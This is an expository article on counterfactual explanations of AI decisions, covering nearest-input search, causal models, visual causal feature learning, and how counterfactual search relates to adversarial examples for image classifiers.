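# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions when the system's inputs are not the variables people reason with

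## What a counterfactual explanation claims and how it is computed

A counterfactual explanation of an AI decision is a statement that the system's output would have been different if a specified thing had been different. The usual example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A bank denies someone a loan because her annual income is £30,000, and tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. People can find these explanations without understanding the system's millions of parameters, by running it again on a slightly different input and comparing the outputs.

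Finding the right change to test is hard when a system's inputs are not the variables people reason with. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, give the hypothetical case of a computer vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. The explanation people want might be that the system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing. But the system takes in pixels, so it has no separate input for clothing that anyone could change. An engineer can brighten the pixels where the coat appears and rerun the system, but Druce and colleagues warn that people who draw conclusions about coats from such edits can be misled. Other researchers have run real tests of pedestrian clothing.

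### Inputs, concepts and interventions

An input variable is a quantity the system takes in directly, such as the brightness of one pixel, the annual-income field on a loan form, or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A concept, or human-level variable, is a property people reason with, such as whether a coat is bright, whether a review is friendly, or where the enemy stands in a video game. The two are distinct even in a table of loan data, where they can be nearly the same. For example, if a clerk mistypes the income, the field may hold 30,000 while the applicant earns £45,000.

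To say what would have happened if a variable had been different, one needs some account of what depends on what. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine each one from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example, with three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
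- meat cooked = flame × meat on

Suppose someone connects the gas (1), turns the knob to high (3), presses the igniter (1) and puts the meat on (1). Then the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out at 3, which stands for well done. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the other causal laws as they were. To intervene on the flame and set it to low, one strikes out the equation for the flame, writes "flame = 1" in its place and solves the system again. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level is still 3, because no equation runs from the flame back to the gas. (In a real kitchen this would be odd, but one can imagine somebody lighting a small kerosene fire in the grill and ignoring the knob.)

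The pedestrian case has the same structure. The clothing, street lighting and camera settings together determine the pixels, and the pixels determine whether the system detects anyone. An input-level intervention changes the pixels directly and leaves the coat as dark as it was, just as setting the flame by hand leaves the gas at 3. A concept-level intervention changes the coat, keeps the lighting and camera settings the same, and lets the pixels change as a result. In both cases the system is rerun on the new pixels to get a new output, but the two interventions may produce different pixels.

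*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, a review by Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step procedure for computing the concept-level version. For the pedestrian, the first step would be to infer from the photograph whatever the causal model leaves unstated about this scene, such as how much light fell on the street and how the pedestrian was standing. The second would be to set the clothing to "bright". The third would be to recompute everything that depends on the clothing, including the pixels, and read off the system's output. Each step calls for knowledge that a person with only the photograph and the detector may lack. Druce and colleagues suggest the shortcut of learning a separate causal model whose variables are already concepts (the pedestrian's height, clothing colour and relative position) and whose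 outcome is the detection. This model leaves out the pixels, and somebody then has to check that it matches what the detector does.

Carloni and colleagues point out that "counterfactual" has two meanings in this literature, which they find "somewhat confusing". In the theory of causation, it refers to what would have happened if some fact had been different. In much of explainable AI, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction, which is much easier to compute than the first kind.

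### Finding the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues wrote with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in mind, and with three uses for an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change in order to get a better one next time. None of these, they argue, depends on explaining the internal logic of the software. In their definition, a counterfactual explanation names some variables and their values, gives other values for those same variables, and adds that with the new values, and "all other variables" constant, the system would have returned a different score. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible. They borrow the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world" for this, and turn it into a search problem. Given the original input $x$, a system $f$ and a desired output $y'$, find the new input $x'$ that solves

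$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The left-hand term is the squared gap between the output at $x'$ and the desired output. The right-hand term, $d$, is the distance between the new input and the old one. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the gap is weighted relative to the distance. In practice, one solves for $x'$ with a modest $\lambda$, then repeatedly raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the desired one.

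Take a made-up lender whose software uses two fields, income and savings, both in thousands of pounds. The score is 2 × income + savings, and the lender approves at 100 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 scores 70, so she is 30 points short. With the square of the ordinary straight-line distance for $d$, the search goes like this:

| $\lambda$ | Income | Savings | Score |
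|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | 13 | 85 |
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 95 |
| 10 | 41.8 | 15.9 | 99.4 |
| 100 | 41.98 | 15.99 | 99.94 |

The answer approaches an income of 42 and savings of 16, which scores exactly 100. Each pound of income counts twice as much as a pound of savings, so income changes by twice as much as savings.

Another way to measure distance is to add up the absolute changes in the two fields, which gives the $L_1$ or Manhattan distance. Raising income alone by 15 closes the gap at a distance of 15, compared with 12 + 6 = 18 for the previous answer and 30 for raising savings alone. The explanation is then that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter and colleagues recommend this distance because it tends to change few variables, which makes the explanation easier to communicate. They also divide each change by how much the field typically varies in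 the data (its median absolute deviation), so that a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. If the typical variation is 5 for income and 20 for savings, the distance is 15/5 = 3 for raising income alone and 30/20 = 1.5 for raising savings alone, and the explanation becomes that she would have got the loan with savings of £40,000.

All three answers are true of this lender's software. Which one is "nearest" depends on how we choose to measure distance, and the software does not determine that choice. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and think it would often be more helpful to give several explanations that take into account what the person can change.

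A counterfactual for a neural network can't be calculated by hand, but the search can use the same optimization methods that trained the network. These methods adjust the weights during training, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a plain straight-line distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which can only be 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling the distance brought the grades back to sensible values, and with the weighted $L_1$ distance the search didn't change the grades at all. One student's explanation was then just that an exam score of 34.0 would have given an average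 prediction.

So even in a table with three columns, the nearest input need not describe a possible student, though people will notice a grade average of −1.6 at once. Most methods for generating counterfactual explanations deal with tables, and there is little work on text, vision or audio, according to LMU Munich's lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*. For images, as Wachter and colleagues remark, essentially the same search was already known as a way to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no relevant difference, yet the output changes.

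### The case for changing inputs directly

Despite these oddities there is a serious argument that changing the inputs is the right thing to do, and that it gives better evidence than causal claims usually have behind them. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make it. To find out whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, a doctor has to estimate, since nobody can give the same patient the same illness twice. A computer system can have the same afternoon as often as one likes. Change one input, keep the others, run it again, and the counterfactual is there to observe. (If the system has some randomness in it, one also has to hold that fixed, or rerun it often enough to average it out.)

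Their definition is stricter than "some change that flips the decision". They first pick a replacement value for each feature, for instance the average in the population. A set of features explains a decision if replacing all of them changes the decision, and replacing only some of them does not. A small example of theirs brings out what this buys. A system has three features, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, each equal to 1, with a replacement value of 0. Its score is

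$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

and it makes a positive decision when the score is at least 1. The score here is 22. Setting $A_3$ to 0 brings it down to 2, a huge drop, and the decision stays the same. Setting $A_1$ alone or $A_2$ alone to 0 leaves 11, and again nothing happens to the decision. Only when both $A_1$ and $A_2$ go to 0 does the decision change, so the pair is the one explanation.

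SHAP, a widely used method, gives each feature a share of the score by averaging its effect over every order in which the features could be added. Here it gives the largest weight, 10, to $A_3$, which makes no difference to the decision, and 6 to each of the other features. SHAP's designers meant it to explain scores, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not fault it for this. They argue that a person who wants to understand the decision should vary the inputs and see whether the decision changes.

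This seems right, and they are careful to limit the claim. A counterfactual explanation identifies which data inputs caused the system to decide as it did. It does not necessarily identify causes outside the system, such as the processes in the world that produced the data. Carloni and colleagues report two cases from Zednik and Boelsen that show why this matters. In the first, a bank's software rejects an application, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have accepted the client if her income had been twice as high. Because the software itself makes the bank's decision, doubling her income really would change the outcome. In the second, a program estimates patients' risk of type 2 diabetes, and a lower weight gives a lower estimate. Whether losing weight would lower a patient's actual risk depends on her body, and the program could be wrong about that.

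In the diabetes case, the mistake comes after the output, when a fact about the estimate is taken for a fact about the disease. In the pedestrian case, the weak point is earlier, between the world and the input, and even the loan case has a slight version of this problem. As an example of their approach, Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain a refusal of credit by saying that the applicant would have got it with a higher income. Their method would show how the system responds to a different number in the income field, but the explanation is about the applicant. If the form was completed correctly, going from the number to the applicant is a small step that few people would hesitate to take, but going from a block of pixels to a coat is a much larger one.

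### From the edited input to the concept

The inference in question runs from "this edited input changes the output" to "the output would have differed had the concept differed". Anyone with access to the system can check the premise by rerunning it. The conclusion needs four further assumptions. (The division into four is this reference's own, and one could cut the matter differently.)

1. The edit is an instance of the concept change. The brightened pixels have to be what the camera would have recorded from a brighter coat. They might instead correspond to a patch of glare on the lens, or to nothing a person could describe in words, like a race of 0.3.
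2. Nothing else the system responds to has changed. An engineer who brightens the coat may leave an unnaturally sharp edge where the edited region stops. If the detector responds to that edge, the new output is a fact about the edge.
3. Other ways of making the same change give the same output. "Brighter clothing" covers a white raincoat as well as a yellow vest. If the system detects the pedestrian in the vest and misses her in the raincoat, a successful edit with the vest does not establish the general claim.
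4. Whoever gives the explanation has treated what the change would bring about in the world as the question requires. Go back to the lender with two fields. If the applicant's income had been £42,000 and her savings had stayed at £10,000, she would have scored 94 and the lender would have refused her. If the better salary had also let her savings grow to £16,000, she would have scored 100. Someone who asks how the software treats the income field wants the savings held fixed, and someone who asks whether a better-paid job would have got her the loan does not.

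Wachter and colleagues hold everything else fixed, and they acknowledge that their method treats the variables as independent of one another. They defend this partly by pointing out that a person checking her file for mistakes is looking for errors in particular fields, and an error in one field does not usually cause an error in another. They add that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. The defence works well for the mistyped income, but less well for the applicant who is thinking of changing jobs, since that can change several variables at once.

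If all four assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. The edited image is then the one the camera would have taken of the pedestrian in a brighter coat, with no stray difference for the detector to respond to. Any other brighter coat would have given the same result, and the coat's further effects are included or left out as the question requires. If any assumption fails, the rerun still shows how the detector responds to the edited pixels, but it does not establish that a brighter coat would have saved the pedestrian, although that may well be true.

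## How concepts are built out of pixels

The inference holds only if the edited pixels are an instance of the concept change, and it is not obvious what makes pixels an instance of a concept, since a photograph has no field labelled "coat". In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) gave an account that starts from the pixels alone. They wanted to identify what in an image causes a behaviour, such as a person's answer or the firing of a neuron, without deciding beforehand which image properties to consider.

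### Pixels constitute features

In their account, a feature is a function that takes in all the pixels of an image and returns a value. Their main example uses grids of black and white pixels, where a horizontal bar is a complete row of black ones. The feature "contains a horizontal bar" returns 1 if some row is entirely black and 0 otherwise. Average brightness is another feature. They call the pixels micro-variables and the features macro-variables. The pixels determine the value of every feature, but a feature's value usually isn't enough to work out most of the pixels, since a bar can be in any row and the other rows can have any pattern.

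Chalupka and colleagues say that the black pixels constitute the bar in the image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause it. Their test for telling the two relations apart is whether one thing can change independently of the other, at least to some extent. In the gas grill, somebody could change the flame without changing the gas. But the colours of the pixels determine whether the grid contains a horizontal bar, so nobody can add or remove a bar without changing a pixel.

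The usual method of intervention therefore doesn't work on features as it stands, because no possible image combines "bar = 1" with a blank grid. Changing a feature requires changing pixels, and there are usually a great many ways to do that. The account has to specify which of them count as interventions.

In the pedestrian example, "the bright coat" could mean the coat on the street, which causes the pixels, or the bright coat-shaped region in the photograph, which is a feature made up of those pixels. An input-level intervention changes the region but nothing in the world that produced the image. Chalupka and colleagues call this a visual manipulation.

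### Two bars and one cause

In their example, two features both predict a behaviour, but only one causes it. Chalupka's doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017), gives the probabilities. The behaviour is whether a certain neuron fires well above its normal rate within half a second of an image appearing. Two hidden facts about the world, each with a probability of 0.5, determine what the image contains. It contains a vertical bar if the first holds (Chalupka suggests "there is a tree nearby") and a horizontal bar if the second holds.

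The neuron responds to horizontal bars but not to vertical bars. It also responds to the tree, by some route that doesn't go through the image. It never fires when there is neither a tree nor a horizontal bar. It fires with probability 1/3 when there is only a tree, with probability 2/3 when there is only a horizontal bar, and always when there are both. The tree is a confounder, a common cause of what is in the image and of the neuron's behaviour.

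Someone who watches the neuron and the images without interfering will find that it fires for two-thirds of the images with a vertical bar and one-third of the images without. Vertical bars are a useful sign of firing because they appear only when the tree is there. Now let an experimenter choose the images herself. The tree is nearby half the time whatever she shows, so an image with only a vertical bar gets a chance of 1/3 on half the occasions and 0 on the rest, which averages to 1/6. A blank image gets exactly the same. In symbols, with $T$ for the behaviour, $I$ for the image and $H$ for the hidden facts, the observer learns

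$$P(T \mid I=i) = \sum_h P(T \mid I=i, H=h)\, P(H=h \mid I=i)$$

and the experimenter learns

$$P(T \mid \text{man}(I=i)) = \sum_h P(T \mid I=i, H=h)\, P(H=h)$$

where "man" stands for a visual manipulation. Only the last factor differs. An image that turns up by itself carries information about the tree, and an image that the experimenter has put there carries none.

| The image contains | Chance of firing, image observed | Chance of firing, image put there |
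|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

The images fall into four groups in the middle column and two in the right-hand column. Chalupka and colleagues call the first grouping the observational partition. It groups two images together if the behaviour is equally probable when each is observed. The second is the causal partition, which groups two images together if the behaviour is equally probable when someone puts each of them there. The visual cause, $C$, is the variable that records an image's causal class, which here is whether it has a horizontal bar. The spurious correlate, $S$, records the differences in prediction that remain inside each causal class. Here, $S$ is whether the image has a vertical bar.

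Together, $C$ and $S$ contain all the information in the image that helps to predict the behaviour, and Chalupka and colleagues prove that no variable with lower Shannon entropy does so. But the visual cause $C$ can itself carry some spurious information. Suppose that there are only two possible images, all black and all white, that the colour affects the behaviour, and that a hidden common cause affects both. Each image is then a class of its own in both partitions. This leaves no differences for $S$ to record, yet the colour still predicts the behaviour partly through the common cause.

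Whether a feature counts as a cause also depends on the behaviour being explained. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) simulated a population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar made half of them produce a single joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fall into a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8. Both bars are therefore causes of this population's behaviour, and the visual cause has four values, one for each combination of bars.

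### Changing one feature and keeping the other

Chalupka and colleagues use these definitions to explain what it means to intervene on a feature. If an image has the values $c$ and $s$, setting $C$ to a new value $c'$ means replacing the image with one that has $C = c'$ and still has $S = s$. For example, adding a horizontal bar to an image with a vertical bar means blackening a row and leaving the vertical bar where it is.

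Removing the horizontal bar requires more care. It is a complete row, so turning any one of its pixels white destroys it. But turning the pixel where the two bars cross white also destroys the vertical bar, so by the definition this is not an intervention on the horizontal bar. Textbook causes such as smoking and diet don't overlap in this way. The definition has to mention the other feature explicitly because the two bars share a pixel.

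Sometimes no suitable image exists. Chalupka and colleagues imagine a case in which $C$ is the average brightness of an image and $S$ is the presence of certain shapes. If the shape is a dark triangle, nobody can raise the brightness to its maximum and keep the triangle, because the only image of maximum brightness is blank white. They don't regard this as a special weakness of their account, since physical constraints rule out many interventions outside images too. That seems a fair reply, but the definition still gives no answer when someone asks what the system would have done with a maximally bright image containing the triangle.

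The general definition of $S$ is also looser than the example with bars suggests. It numbers the observational classes inside each causal class, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Among images without a horizontal bar, let the blank ones be number 1 and the ones with a vertical bar number 2. Among images with a horizontal bar, let the ones with both bars be number 1 and the others number 2. "Add a horizontal bar and keep $S$ the same" now turns a blank image into one with both bars. Either numbering gives the right response from the neuron, but no one who asked for this edit would mean to add a vertical bar too. The example avoids this problem because Chalupka and colleagues recognised a vertical bar in two of the four classes and numbered the classes accordingly. They could not have derived that numbering from the probabilities alone.

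In their 2015 paper, Chalupka and colleagues use a weaker definition that accepts any image in the target causal class, whatever else changes. This is enough for predicting the behaviour, because all images in a causal class have the same effect on it by definition. (Images that fall under the same everyday concept may have different effects, so a change in the concept can be ambiguous.) But the definition is too weak for someone who wants to know that only the bar changed.

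### What observation can settle

Finding the causal partition by brute force would require showing every possible image many times. A black-and-white grid of only ten by ten pixels allows $2^{100}$ images, or about $10^{30}$. The main theorem in this work, the causal coarsening theorem, is meant to avoid this. Under the theorem, images that predict the behaviour equally well almost always have the same effect on it. The causal partition may merge observational classes, as it merges the blank images with the vertical-bar images, but it almost never splits one. An experimenter who has sorted the images by observation then needs to test only one image from each class, or four images in the bars example.

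A made-up exception best shows the precise meaning of "almost always". It involves two equally common images, A and B, and one hidden fact that holds half the time.

- With A, the chance of the behaviour is 0.2 if the fact fails and 0.6 if it holds. The fact holds on 75% of the occasions when A turns up.
- With B, the chance is 0.4 if the fact fails and 0.8 if it holds. The fact holds on 25% of the occasions when B turns up.

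An observer sees the behaviour half the time with either image, because $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.6$ and $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8$ both equal 0.5. An experimenter sees it with probability 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the images differ in their effect, but the confounder exactly cancels that difference in the observer's data. If the 75% were 76%, the observer would see 0.504 for A, and the images would fall into different observational classes. The exceptions all depend on an exact balance of this kind, and they have zero volume in the space of all possible probabilities, just as a line on a page has no area.

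The original theorem was that, for a fixed observational partition, almost all the probability distributions that produce it have a causal partition that only merges the observational classes. In his thesis, Chalupka thanks Jiji Zhang for finding an error in an earlier version and proves a different theorem. He fixes both the causal partition and a grouping of the images by how probable each is given the hidden facts, and shows that exceptions are negligible among the distributions that fit both.

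Using the theorem still requires an extra assumption. Two images share an observational class only if some equation between probabilities holds exactly. It can hold because the images have the same underlying probabilities, as two images with a horizontal bar in different rows do, or because different numbers happen to balance, as with A and B. Both cases occupy an equally negligible volume in the space of distributions. Chalupka acknowledges this and assumes that accidental balances don't occur, on the ground that nature does contain macro-variables. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that results of this type matter only if one accepts volume in that space as a guide to which distributions will occur. These are reasonable working assumptions for a neuroscientist short of laboratory time, but they are assumptions about the world that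 the proof does not establish.

### Learning to make the right change

Chalupka and colleagues also trained networks to carry out interventions on features automatically. What they call a manipulator takes an image and a desired causal class and looks for the most similar image in that class. A neural network, trained on images labelled with their causal classes, stands in for the behaviour. The program then searches for the image $j$ that minimises

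$$(1-\alpha)\,|C(j) - \hat{c}| + \alpha\, d(j, i)$$

where $i$ is the original image, $C(j)$ is the network's estimate for the new one, $\hat{c}$ is the desired value, $d$ is the distance between the images and $\alpha$ sets the balance. This is nearly the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The manipulator doesn't check that the spurious correlate has stayed the same. It relies on the new image being close to the old one, which Chalupka and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

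They add a check against the real behaviour. After each round they showed the altered images to the system under study, which for the bars was the simulated neuron, recorded what it did, added the results to the training data and trained the network again. In the first round almost 40% of the alterations failed, meaning that the network's output indicated a horizontal bar had appeared or disappeared but the neuron's chance of firing had not changed. After twenty rounds only about 6% failed, and the program was adding and removing horizontal bars, leaving vertical bars alone and changing fewer irrelevant pixels.

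In the first round, the network had already learned from correct causal labels, and the search worked as intended, finding small edits that changed the network's output. Yet two out of five of these edits did not make the concept change. Anyone who had read those failed edits as evidence about horizontal bars would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake from the network's outputs alone. The error fell only after repeated tests on the neuron.

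The second experiment used handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and replaced the neuron with people, so the behaviour was now a person's judgement that an image showed, say, a 7. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one per digit, and each altered 1,000 images so that its digit would appear or disappear. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then typed in the digit they saw, or a question mark if they saw none. Five people judged each of the 10,000 images. The researchers added the altered images to the training data with the majority answers for the next round.

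The error fell over the rounds here too, but the alterations grew larger, whereas for the bars their size had stayed about the same. Chalupka and colleagues explain that a successful alteration has to change large parts of a digit, such as whole strokes. When a 9 had to become a 0, later rounds progressively replaced the features of the 9 with those of a 0. So at first, the images that the networks accepted as 0s were closer to the original 9 than the ones people would accept. Both experiments are small, and to illustrate the theory, Chalupka and colleagues chose problems that are easy for computer vision. The digit experiment still directly tests whether an edit produces the concept people have in mind, and it needed about 200 human judges in every round.

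### A classifier with nothing hidden

Now suppose the behaviour is the output of an image classifier that receives only the image and always gives the same output for the same image. What follows is an inference from Chalupka and colleagues' definitions, not a result they present.

A tree can affect this classifier only through the image. The probability of a given output is the same whether an image occurs naturally or someone supplies it, and it is either 0 or 1. The observational and causal partitions therefore coincide, and their classes are the sets of images that receive the same output. Each causal class contains a single observational class, so the spurious correlate has only one value and there is nothing for an intervention to hold fixed. The visual cause of "pedestrian detected" is whatever property all the images with that output share, which may be only that they receive that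 output. Intervening on this cause means replacing the image with any image from another class. The new image could show a realistic, brighter coat or differ only in scattered pixels that no one would notice, as long as the output changes.

These sets need not match any human word. Suppose a classifier labels ten-by-ten grids, some of which contain one horizontal bar, with about 3% of the other pixels black at random. It outputs "bar" whenever ten or more pixels are black. It will hardly ever be wrong on such grids, since a grid with a bar has at least ten black pixels and a grid without one typically has about three. But if someone turns one pixel of the bar white in a grid with three stray black pixels, the bar is gone, twelve black pixels remain, and the classifier still outputs "bar". It also outputs "bar" for ten scattered black pixels. The classifier's causal partition divides the grids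 by whether they have at least ten black pixels, which agrees with the word "bar" only on the grids that people were likely to try. This partition has a short description, but the partition of a large neural network may not.

By the same reasoning, the vertical bar, which was only a spurious correlate of the neuron's firing, is a cause of the output of a network trained to predict that firing. If the network has learned to predict perfectly from images as they naturally occur, it outputs 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the four kinds of image, so pasting a vertical bar into a blank grid raises its output from 0 to 1/3. It is then true that the prediction would have been higher with a vertical bar, but false that the neuron would have been more likely to fire, much as with the program that estimates the risk of diabetes.

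The account's classes may have no names, which is close to the point of its original purpose. Chalupka rejects the idea that there is one true set of variables for describing the world, and observes that an insect might sort images by brightness, edges and motion where people sort them by objects and faces. A method that tested only named features could never discover that a neuron responds to something else. By the same standard, if a classifier counts black pixels, the method is right to identify that count as the visual cause of the classifier's output.

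Kinney and Watson object that a partition built from probabilities alone can be useless to people who want to act on it. In their example, the cause is what someone smokes and the effect is the age at which they die. Marlboro smokers have a 2.6% chance of dying before 50 and smokers of other brands have a 2.4% chance, so the method separates them, although for most purposes the brand doesn't matter. It also puts death before 50 and death after 90 into one class, because in the example the two are equally probable whatever a person smokes. Kinney and Watson propose grouping causes and effects by how much they matter to a particular decision-maker, which in this case separates smokers from non-smokers and early deaths from late ones.

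Their remedy suits someone choosing what to do, but a person who wants an explanation of an AI decision may have no such list of values to offer. The objection still applies to explanations. The system's behaviour determines the causal partition, but not which classes people have words for. Someone has to supply the word, specify which images it covers, and check those images against the outputs. Research on causal abstraction addresses this task for more complicated models, but the check is quick for the pixel counter. Every grid with a bar gets the output "bar", but so do many grids without one. The explanation "the output would have been different had there been no bar" is therefore true of some edits that remove the bar and false of others.

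## Why the smallest change to an input may change no concept

A pedestrian detector may change its output because a coat is brighter, or because thousands of pixels have each changed by an amount that nobody would notice. Only the brighter coat supports an explanation about coats, but the search for the nearest input does not favour it, because the search selects only for a small distance and a new output. In a photograph, the smallest edit that changes the output is usually one that no one could describe.

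### One search with two uses

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, formulate the search for a counterfactual explanation and the search for an adversarial example as the same problem, which is to find the nearest input to a given input $x$ that the classifier puts in a different class. The solution is a counterfactual explanation if $x$ is a loan application, but usually an adversarial example if $x$ is a photograph. Researchers had been running this search on image classifiers since 2014 for purposes other than explanation.

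A made-up detector makes it easier to see why photographs go wrong. It takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and computes the score

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i$$

About half the weights $w_i$ are +1 and the rest are −1, in no visible pattern. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is 0 or more, and the constant $b$ makes the average score 0. Suppose a pixel's brightness typically differs from its average by 50 steps. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so a typical score is only about $50 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5{,}000$ from zero. One photograph scores −10,000, twice the typical distance from zero, so the detector reports no pedestrian.

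If we brighten each pixel of weight +1 by one step and darken each pixel of weight −1 by one step, assuming no pixel is already at the end of its range, each pixel adds 1 to the score. The score rises by 10,000 and the detector reports a pedestrian, although no pixel has changed by more than 1/255 of the range. If the same one-step changes had random signs, they would shift the score by only about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so ordinary camera noise of this size has almost no effect on the score.

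An engineer could instead edit the coat, brightening all 500 of its pixels by 100 steps. Roughly as many of these pixels have weight −1 as +1, so the score typically moves by about 2,200 and is as likely to fall as to rise. The search will never choose this edit, because it doesn't change the decision and is much further from the original photograph than the scattered edit, at a straight-line distance of about 2,236 compared with 100.

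The sum of absolute changes, which Wachter and colleagues prefer, doesn't help either. By this measure, the scattered edit and a sparse edit that switches about 40 well-chosen pixels between black and white both have a distance of 10,000, while the coat edit has a distance of 50,000. The sparse edit makes specks that people could see, but they don't form a coat.

The problem comes from the number of inputs. Changing every pixel by one step raises the score in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical spread of scores grows only with the square root of that number. In a table with two fields, one step in each adds 2 to a score that typically varies by about 70. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 values, so one step in each adds nearly 200,000 to a score that typically varies by about 22,000.

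Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much this arithmetic explains. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) credits the linear account to Goodfellow and colleagues and reports several rivals. Tanay and Griffin argue that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues hold that classifiers learn patterns that people don't use, and that these patterns predict the label but small edits can destroy them. If so, an adversarial edit can be good evidence about what the classifier responds to, but it still isn't evidence about coats.

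### Meaning, truth and distance

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" but gave two reasons why the overlap didn't threaten their proposal. First, researchers who study adversarial examples mostly use distance measures that favor small changes to many inputs, and these measures are a poor choice for explanations. Second, the altered images lie outside the space of real images, so they don't describe possible worlds.

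Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Su and colleagues made a network misclassify most images by changing a single pixel in each. Other researchers printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and found that they were still misclassified, so such images can exist in the world. Browne and Swift think good explanations differ from baffling ones in the meaning of the variables that change. An applicant understands what income is, but a factor that people would consider relevant in a photograph is spread over many pixels.

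They would like to run the search over a network's internal units instead, if those units turn out to have meanings. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" but would have labelled it "car" if a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. When they wrote, it was an open question whether real networks have such units. They cite one unit that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

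Freiesleben agrees that one search can produce both, but denies that they are the same kind of object. His definitions start from an alternative, meaning any input whose output differs from that of the original.

- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from the original.
- An adversarial is an alternative within some chosen distance $\epsilon$ that the classifier gets wrong, judged by a true label that usually comes from people.

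A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand. To show that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples, Freiesleben imagines a digit classifier that is never wrong. A search for the input nearest to a 3 that the classifier puts in another class may return something that looks like a 9. Because the classifier makes no mistakes, that input is a 9, and the classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

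The distance condition is less important to him, but it rules out changes that don't affect the decision. Suppose a refused applicant sees an alternative that makes the same changes as the nearest one but also changes her gender. Gender will look to her like part of the reason, even though the software may ignore it. An attacker doesn't need the smallest change, and an edit somewhat larger than necessary often fools other models too.

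Freiesleben also argues against using semantics to distinguish attacks from counterfactuals. People have designed attacks on tabular data whose fields all have clear meanings (his example is an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has), and others have produced sensible counterfactuals for images without using any named features. His objection seems right as an objection to a definition, but his own criterion, whether the output is correct, is the wrong one for judging whether a concept has changed.

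Suppose an engineer adds the scattered pattern to the image in which the detector missed a pedestrian, and the detector now reports her. The new output is correct, so the edited image is not an adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, but her coat is exactly as dark as before. Whenever an explanation concerns a mistake, an edit can produce the right output without changing any concept. The condition has a different problem with loans. Freiesleben's definition allows adversarials only where there is a true label, but, as Browne and Swift observe, the bank's decision settles who gets the money, and there is no independent fact to check it against.

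Browne and Swift ask what the changed variables mean, which is the more useful question, but a meaningful variable can still be given a meaningless value. For example, one search returned 0.3 for a student's race, even though everybody understood what that variable meant.

### How close the solutions come

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the solutions mathematically. They took Wachter and colleagues' search with straight-line distance and two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and assumed that the classifier's score $f$ is linear near the input, with weights $w$. All three methods then push the input in the same direction, along $w$, and differ only in how far they push it. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the gap between the actual score and a target score $t$, as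 in the lender example, the changes for the nearest-input search and for DeepFool work out as

$$\delta_{\text{nearest}} = \frac{t - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + 1/\lambda}\, w \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With a target of 0, the search for an explanation approaches DeepFool's answer as $\lambda$ grows. We can check this with the lender's software, which weighted income by 2 and savings by 1. The applicant was 30 points short, and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, so DeepFool adds $30/5 = 6$ times each weight to the matching input. That gives an income of 42 and savings of 16, which is also the limit of the search. At $\lambda = 10$, the search had reached 41.8 and 15.9, about 0.26 from DeepFool's answer.

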